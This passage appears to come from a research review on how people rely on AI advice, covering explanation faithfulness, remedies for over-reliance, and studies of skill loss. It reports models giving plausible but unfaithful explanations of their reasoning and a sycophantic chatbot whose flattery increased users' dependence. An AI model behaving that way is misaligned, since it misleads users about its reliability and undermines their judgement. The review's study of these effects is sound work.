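In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust a model's explanation less when it is deliberately false. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI. Each of the AI's suggestions came with no explanation, an ordinary one, or one that the researchers had told the model to make false.

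When people rated the suggestions one at a time, the kind of explanation did not significantly affect their trust, but when they ranked several side by side, they placed those with false explanations lower. The comparison may have helped them notice that an explanation was odd or didn't fit the headline. Chatbot users usually see one reply at a time, like the people who rated suggestions singly.

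The experiment is only indirect evidence about faithfulness. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know whether the ordinary explanations were true accounts of how the model had chosen its headlines, so their participants may have been comparing deliberate falsehoods with accidental ones. A model told to write a false explanation may also write a clumsier one than the unfaithful explanations that models give without being told to. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes the more common problem as explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, which can make users overconfident in a model's decisions.

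*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations made no significant difference to people's trust in a language model's plans. People trusted a conventional planning program much more, and the researchers concluded that the correctness of the plans was a key reason. Explanations may have less influence when people can see for themselves whether a plan works.

### Which sentences mattered

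Each step in a model's reasoning trace appears to lead to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving simple maths problems. To find what influenced a given sentence, the researchers deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the given sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

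The researchers then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions. Each question showed a sentence from a trace and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. Random guessing would score 25%. People averaged 29%, and nobody reached 50%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised the score only to 40%. People who spent longer on a question, used AI more often or had a scientific background did no better.

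One of the problems shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without it, the model started to discuss what to find first. The natural choice is an earlier sentence that restates the problem and includes the figure of 60 metres, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the figure was still in the question.

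A reader who chose the sentence with the figure would have understood the maths. The test measures what influenced the next sentence, not what determined the final answer. The results are therefore weak evidence that readers misunderstand why a model gave an answer, but good evidence that they can't reconstruct from the text alone how one sentence led to another. People's expectations were especially misleading for Qwen3-32B, where they scored 20.9%, worse than guessing. For DeepSeek-R1 they scored 37.8%.

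Long traces are also difficult to read. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens, or fragments of words, on maths questions. The researchers built a display that divides a trace into labelled phases with short summaries. In a study with 18 people, it helped them describe the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did. The researchers do not claim that the trace describes the model's underlying computation. If the trace is unfaithful, a clearer display may make a false account easier to believe.

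### Predicting the next mistake

A false account of how an advisor works can mislead people about its future answers as well as its present one. If the woman on warfarin believes the chatbot compared the known effects of both drugs, when it mainly followed the wording of her question, she may expect it to be right about any two well-studied drugs, however she phrases the question. She would then have no reason to be careful with her wording, even though that is what would make the chatbot fail.

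*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed the method that Mayne's tests follow. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth ran such a test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

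Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the explanation, because nobody reconsidered the question without one.

The explanations were least adequate for the questions people found hardest. When the follow-up changed only a word such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one. They could often succeed by expecting the same answer again. When the follow-up changed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than tossing a coin. Hong and Roth found that explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed. They also describe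 people abandoning correct predictions because of a persuasive detail. One person noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would answer that police officers are dangerous.

These gains are much smaller than those in Mayne's tests, where explanations reduced predictor models' errors by up to about a third. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the difference may not mean that people are worse than models at using explanations. Mayne's cases were also mostly structured records with a limited number of facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes in replies to open-ended requests, which are closer to what chatbot users encounter. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictor models. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations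 helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, but many of those claims were wrong. All the predictors were models, so the effect on people is uncertain.

Bad predictions matter because people can't check every answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 questions about medicines wrong, and 8 of those errors are among the 20 questions whose wording suggested an answer. A user has time to check 20 answers, and checking always reveals an error. If she knows that wording is the problem, she can check those 20 answers and find 8 of the 10 errors. But suppose the chatbot tells her that it is less reliable on newer drugs, when a drug's age makes no difference. If she checks 20 answers about newer drugs, she will find only about 2 errors, no more than by checking at random, and she will trust the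 other 80 answers more than she should.

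## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

If people can't tell from an explanation which answers to doubt, designers can change how the system gives its advice. Researchers have tried delaying the advice, adding expressions of uncertainty to it, and adjusting what the system shows based on how much a person trusts it.

Such a change can reduce over-reliance and still lead people to make more mistakes overall. Daniel, from the earlier example, follows 80% of the answers of an advisor that is right 90 times in 100, so for every 100 answers he accepts 8 wrong ones and rejects 18 right ones. Suppose a warning makes him follow only 60% of the answers, chosen no more carefully. He now accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 36 right ones. His total mistakes have risen from 26 to 42, but a researcher who reported only the wrong answers he accepted would conclude that the warning helped.

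### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing features push people to think about a question before they accept a machine's answer. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 test of the idea by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard, with about 200 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The three delayed versions produced similar results, so the table combines them.

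| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points but hardly changed the overall score. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. The figures imply that people found the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions when they saw the advice immediately, and on about 67% with cognitive forcing. That loss cancelled most of the gain from reduced over-reliance. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, cognitive forcing would lower their overall score by nearly 3 points.

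*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a gentler version, in which the system gives only part of its explanation and leaves people to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. Working out the rest therefore seems to have helped people less than being told it would have. This fits the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Because the finding covers only wrong suggestions, it is unclear whether people also rejected more right ones.

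### Advice on request or only on disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs gave a verdict of "match" or "mismatch". In each of three experiments, the researchers compared showing all the information alongside the photographs with holding some of it back.

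In the first experiment, 80 people could request the verdict, and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. On pairs the AI got right, people made more mistakes when they had to request the verdict than when it was always visible. They did somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, but that difference could be due to chance, and their overall scores did not change. People who requested a verdict followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

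In the second experiment, the verdict was always visible and 77 people could request a percentage rating of how similar the faces were. Those who requested it followed the verdict less often, which hurt them mainly when the verdict was right. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for the rating when they already doubted the verdict.

In the third experiment, 86 people used a selective system. They judged each pair alone, and the AI gave its verdict only if it disagreed with them. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all decisions.

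| | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its verdict | – | 1.92% |
| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The increase is clearer in the first two experiments than in the third, where people rejected fewer correct verdicts overall. People in the third experiment resisted correction after committing to an answer, keeping a wrong first answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly disagreed. But they kept a correct first answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, so their rejections were far from random.

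Another weakness of the selective system was that it showed no verdict when a person had already made the same mistake as the AI. Counting those cases, people agreed with about 38% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 28% when they always saw the verdict. People using the selective system still made slightly fewer mistakes in total, although the difference could be due to chance. Such a system also requires the person to answer first, and people who ask a chatbot an open question often don't have an answer yet.

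### Putting doubt into words

Expressions of doubt can reduce over-reliance more than a delay can, because a system could attach them mainly to the answers most likely to be wrong, while a delay applies to every answer.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested whether an AI's expressions of doubt reduce over-reliance. In their study, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. The gain in accuracy seemed to come from accepting fewer wrong answers, although people still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

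Wording can help only if the model's confidence reflects, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to those answers. They measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between the two levels of confidence, and the discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones than people's confidence does.

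People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence narrowed both gaps.

The second gap matters more for deciding which answers to check. A user with limited time catches more mistakes if she knows where they are likely to be, and wording that reflects the model's confidence can show her. But Steyvers and colleagues measured how confident people were, so their results don't show how many people would act on the wording.

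### Labels, percentages and sources

Products could also show confidence outside the text of an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) call such features factuality indicators. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's reply about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some replies were right and others wrong, and the wrong one about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw only the reply. Others also saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or sources with confident or doubtful wording.

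The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so a wrong reply was as likely as a right one to carry a high-confidence label. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 when the indicated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The averages for right and wrong replies were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings as much as whether the reply was right. The label had about the same effect on right and wrong replies, which means that a low-confidence label made people doubt both.

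On these figures, an accurate confidence label would help only a little. If a system labelled 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones as high-confidence, the label would add about 0.09 points to the existing 0.15-point difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers. People were rating one screenshot, and they might respond differently if they had to act on the answer.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One participant thought she wouldn't need to check a very confident system's answer because the system had already checked it.

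The different indicators no longer affected trust once people learned whether the reply was right. Trust then fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale for wrong replies and rose by about half a point for right ones. People who had seen a high-confidence indicator lost more trust overall, so a company that displays unreliable confidence figures may damage its reputation.

### Explanations that depend on trust

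A feature that helps one person may harm another, such as a warning shown to someone who already rejects too many right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore changed what each person saw according to how much that person trusted the AI at the time.

Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and then learned which answer was right. After each problem, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task, based on all their experience with it so far.

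These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's and their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

If a person's last rating was 4 or lower, the system added a supporting explanation to its next answer. If the rating was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation, giving a reason the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds in advance for every option, right or wrong. The table shows the range of improvements across three groups: doctors, laypeople with an AI that stated its confidence accurately, and laypeople with an overconfident one.

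| | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error the explanation was meant to reduce | Under-reliance, down 13–31% | Over-reliance, down 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The figure of "up to 38%" comes from one group's low-trust problems, and only from those where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Total inappropriate reliance adds the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to and the share of its right answers that they refused to switch to, so it can be as high as 200%. A fall of 38% therefore doesn't mean that people made 38% fewer mistakes.

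Srinivasan and Thomason don't specify whether the 38% fall is relative or in percentage points. In a later test, the sum was 83.5% with unchanged advice. From there, a relative fall would leave about 52% and a fall in percentage points would leave about 46%, so the two readings are fairly close.

That later test used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each group. When trust was high, counter-explanations cut the share of wrong answers people accepted from 56.4% to 42.4%. When trust was low, supporting explanations cut the share of right answers they rejected from 65.1% to 44.4%. Accuracy on these problems rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

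Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. Supporting explanations on every problem lowered doctors' accuracy, and constant counter-explanations made laypeople who used the overconfident AI do worse when their trust was high. In a separate experiment, making users pause for 10 seconds after the advice reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. When their trust was low, showing them a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking made little difference. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning.

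The groups were small, with only 20 or 30 people each, and usually fewer than ten people in a group had enough high- or low-trust problems for the researchers to calculate individual rates. The explanations may also have changed who reported high or low trust later, which makes the groups harder to compare. A trust rating of 9 or 10 is not necessarily a mistake, and Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may do no harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

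### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Comparing remedies across experiments is difficult because the tasks and advisors differ. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three remedies on the same tasks. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. The advice carried a disclaimer about relying on it, had its uncertain parts highlighted, or gave reasoning without stating an answer.

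The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

Most remedies, like the warning Daniel received, change how many answers people accept without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers a person accepts from the percentage of right answers they accept measures this ability. A person who can't tell the two apart scores 0, and one who always can scores 100. Daniel accepted 80% of both right and wrong answers before the warning and 60% of both after it, so he scored 0 each time.

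A disclaimer or a pause has this effect because it comes with right and wrong answers alike, so it gives people a reason to be more careful but no information about which answers are wrong. Careful people who don't know enough to judge an answer will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. With the warning, Daniel got 16 fewer yes-or-no questions right, because he avoided 2 mistakes and made 18 new ones. For the warning to do as much good as harm, accepting a wrong answer would have to be nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

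People get better at choosing which answers to accept if right and wrong answers differ in a way they notice. Wording that matches the model's confidence creates such a difference, as do links to evidence if people open them. A pause can also help people who know the subject by giving them time to use what they know. In the meals experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient on 49% of the questions the AI got wrong, so the immediate advice led many people to ignore knowledge they had. Money and feedback probably helped Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers use what they knew too, since they could check the answers with simple arithmetic.

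Srinivasan and Thomason's results are encouraging by this measure. In their test with a real model, total inappropriate reliance fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. That figure is 100 minus the score just described, so the score nearly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8. It isn't clear why explanations written for both right and wrong answers would help people choose when to rely on the AI. The explanations may have led people to reconsider a question they would otherwise have settled by their general opinion of the AI.

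### The cost in time, and whether people would keep it on

A remedy that works in an experiment has to be worth the trouble outside it. The time that a pause costs for each wrong answer it prevents someone from accepting is:

length of the pause ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × reduction in the share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose an advisor is wrong 10% of the time, and a 10-second pause per answer reduces the share of wrong answers a user accepts by 10 percentage points. The user then waits 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for each mistake avoided, even if the user rejects no extra right answers. With an advisor that is wrong 1% of the time, the wait is nearly three hours. The woman on warfarin might accept that much waiting for questions about her medicines, but few people would accept it for recipes.

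People also dislike the effort. Communications of the ACM reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. In the meals experiment, participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, although even they preferred immediate advice.

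Using a remedy only when it is needed would reduce these drawbacks, but the system needs a way to detect when that is. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust from their earlier answers and the AI's record. Their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with the ratings people gave, and were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. A chatbot could ask people directly, but asking after every reply would add another interruption. Outside an experiment, people also seldom find out straight away whether an answer was right, so they would have less to base their ratings on.

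Participants in these experiments mostly had to accept any delay or explanation the researchers imposed. In the face-matching experiments, they could choose whether to see the similarity rating, and they requested it for only 12.6% of the pairs, so people may often skip an optional check. A hospital could require its staff to give their own answer first, or to wait, before accepting a machine's advice about a dose, but someone using a chatbot at home could switch to one that answers immediately.

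## Studies of dependence and skill over time

Most of the experiments so far lasted one session and measured people while they had the advisor. To detect dependence, researchers can give some people the advisor for a while, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with that of people who never had it.

The comparison group matters because people's skills change even without a chatbot. Suppose two groups of students each score 50 on a test. One group then practises with a chatbot and the other without, and on a later unaided test the chatbot group scores 55 and the other group 60. The chatbot group has improved, but it has learned less than the other group. Without the other group's scores, the chatbot would appear to have done no harm. If the later scores had been 45 and 50, the chatbot group would have lost some of the skill it started with.

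*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who already have a skill from people who are still forming it. The same person can be in both groups. For example, an experienced programmer is a beginner with an unfamiliar tool. Randomised experiments have mostly tested people who are still learning, so they are better evidence about reduced learning than about the loss of existing skills.

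### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice problems. All students had their notes and textbook, and two of the groups also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. One chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had instructions to give hints but never the full solution. In the table, the score for each chatbot group is the average score of students without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

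| | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| With GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| With GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores compared with the textbook. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

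Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch, because they most often just asked it for the answer. It could also have misled them, since it answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly. But its logical errors did not clearly lower scores on the matching exam problems, which suggests that students copied its solutions without studying them.

This evidence for the crutch explanation is weaker than it looks. In the same analysis, the estimated exam penalty for problems that GPT Base always got right was 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, so there may have been no penalty on those problems. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld solutions and had instructions that contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. The trial can't show which of these differences protected the students' learning.

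Students took the exam at the end of the same session, so the results show that they learned less from a lesson, but not whether they forgot mathematics they already knew or how long the gap lasted.

A much longer study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), found larger losses. It used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students and compared students who took up AI at different times. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished homework 30% faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. However, the students chose when to start using AI, so those who started because they were losing interest in school might have fallen behind anyway.

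### Learning to program with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In the trial, 52 programmers attempted two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. They had up to 35 minutes and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

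The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the scale, although the paper gives it as 17%. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how the library works. Programmers also need to be able to find errors in order to check code that an AI has written.

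From screen recordings, the researchers sorted people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
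| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may prevent the harm, but the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

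Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could, so participants had little reason to learn the library. A programmer who expected to need the library later at work might have used the assistant differently.

Two other studies also suggest that the effect depends on how people use the help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked for help did not predict their improvement once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability.

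*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, practice habits that suggested AI use were associated with slower improvement, but this was not true for users who had qualified for two elite competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. One explanation is that contests without AI select people who used it to learn rather than to avoid learning. The links in both studies are correlations, and less motivated people may practise less and also rely more on AI.

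### Judging the news for a month

In an MIT Media Lab study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested people three times over four weeks. Sixty-seven people completed the study. In each session, participants first judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged four new items alone.

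People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot than before. Their unaided scores changed as follows between the first session and the last:

| Unaided test | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|
| At the start of the session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points (could be due to chance) |
| At the end of the session, after using the chatbot | −15.3 points |

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15-point fall as relative to people's performance before the study. The paper compares the end of the last session with the end of the first, by which time people had already used the chatbot. The test at the start of each session measures lasting skill better, and it shows no clear evidence of a loss.

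Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependency or tiredness lowered the scores at the end of sessions. Tiredness could explain the results only if it got worse from one session to the next, which could happen if people grew bored with the task. A group that did the same sessions without a chatbot could have settled this, but the study had no such group. Participants also discussed only 12 items with the chatbot in a month, which seems too few to weaken a skill.

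### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

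| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less focused and motivated when working without it.

A comparison of this kind can't show what caused the fall, because other changes at the same time could also explain it. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload may have lowered detection. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues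 adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, yet doctors using AI in their study found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. Either the doctors had become much worse at searching for adenomas themselves, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

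A comparison with similar clinics that did not use AI would have helped to separate these explanations. If the detection rate at those clinics had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, AI could account for only about 2 points of the 6-point drop. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for periods with and without the system.

### Essays and brain activity

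In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble than the others quoting from essays they had just written.

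A person who lets a chatbot write has less to do, so weaker connectivity while using the tool doesn't show that they have lost an ability. The fourth session was a better test of dependence, because people who had used ChatGPT in earlier sessions now wrote without it. But only 18 people took part, and they were split between those giving up ChatGPT and those trying it for the first time. Those giving it up had also practiced writing unaided less during the study than the group they were compared with.

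In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in how the paper reports its results. They also questioned whether other researchers could reproduce the analysis.

### Wanting to use the advisor again

People may also find an advisor hard to give up because they like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested flattering advice in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked with a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

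People who want to return to an advisor are not necessarily dependent on it, since people also return to a good doctor. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, but did not follow them for months to see whether they stopped asking friends. The worry is that flattery makes people want more advice regardless of how good it is. Users who judge chatbots by how satisfying the replies are could come to rely most on one that rarely corrects them.

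In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were paid online workers who may just have wanted to finish sooner, so this is weak evidence that they couldn't manage without AI.

### When AI help improves unaided skill

AI help can also improve people's ability to work alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. The gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from the gains from help written by human tutors.

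The comparison group helps explain why this result looks so much better than Bastani's. People without ChatGPT had no help at all, whereas the Turkish students without a chatbot had a textbook, their notes and a teacher's review of the topic. A chatbot may therefore help someone studying alone more than someone in a well-run class.

Reyes reports a randomised trial in which students allowed to use AI learned more and kept the gains a week later. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but a week later, writing unaided, they did better on style and relevance. The improvement was larger among students who had used AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text wrote better essays at first, but not once they had to write without it. Students allowed to use AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, and they found learning more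 enjoyable.

This trial is stronger evidence of lasting benefit than Bastani's is of lasting harm, because its unaided test came a week later, while Bastani's came in the same session. The comparison between the two kinds of user is less reliable because students chose how to use the AI.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

A real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Few people regret being slower at long division, and a doctor who finds more cancers with a machine than she did alone serves her patients better. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert summarized this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the other side as the risk that a biased system makes mistakes on a massive scale.

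Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often the tool is available. Let b be a person's success rate before they had the tool, a their rate with it, and u their unaided rate after getting used to it. If the tool is available for a share p of the work, the person does better overall than before when:

p > (b − u) ÷ (a − u)

Suppose a doctor used to find adenomas in 28% of patients, but now finds them in 36% with AI and only 22% without it. She does better overall than before if the AI is available for more than about 43% of her patients. If it is available for 99% of them, her loss of unaided skill barely lowers her average.

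In Budzyń's study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 25.3% with the system on. If the system caused the whole drop, the centres were better off without it, even if it was always available. The comparison is weak evidence either way if the patients had changed.

An average also leaves out some of the risk. A failure that affects every hospital at once is worse than the same number of failures spread over a year, because no hospital can send its patients to another. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and if all doctors train this way, there may be nobody who can tell that an update has made the system worse.

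### Telling harmless offloading from harmful dependence

To find out whether handing a task to an advisor harms people, researchers would need to randomly assign them to work with or without one for months, and test their unaided skill at the start and the end. Another unaided test after a few weeks of practice would show how easily a weakened skill comes back. This matters because a driver who needs a day to get used to a paper map again has lost much less than one who can no longer learn to read it.

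When the advisor will stay available, testing how people respond to its errors is more important than testing how well they do without it. Researchers could plant the same errors in advice to long-term and new users. If long-term users caught as many errors as new users, their weaker unaided skill might do them little harm, but if they caught fewer, they would be less safe even with the advisor working normally.

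People's beliefs about their own ability matter too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) argues for separating the quality of what people produce with AI from what they understand, how able they think they are, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who knows they can no longer do a task alone can arrange a backup. The woman on warfarin could stop reading leaflets with little danger if she knew she needed a pharmacist's number for when the chatbot was unavailable. She would be in more danger if she wrongly believed that years of good answers had taught her which painkillers were safe.

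## Records of real use, surveys and documented harms

An experiment can show how a chatbot's answer affects people, because the researchers control the answer and can compare people who saw it with people who didn't. To find out how often people get such answers in ordinary life, and what they do afterwards, researchers have to use conversation logs, surveys and reports of individual cases, all of which are incomplete.

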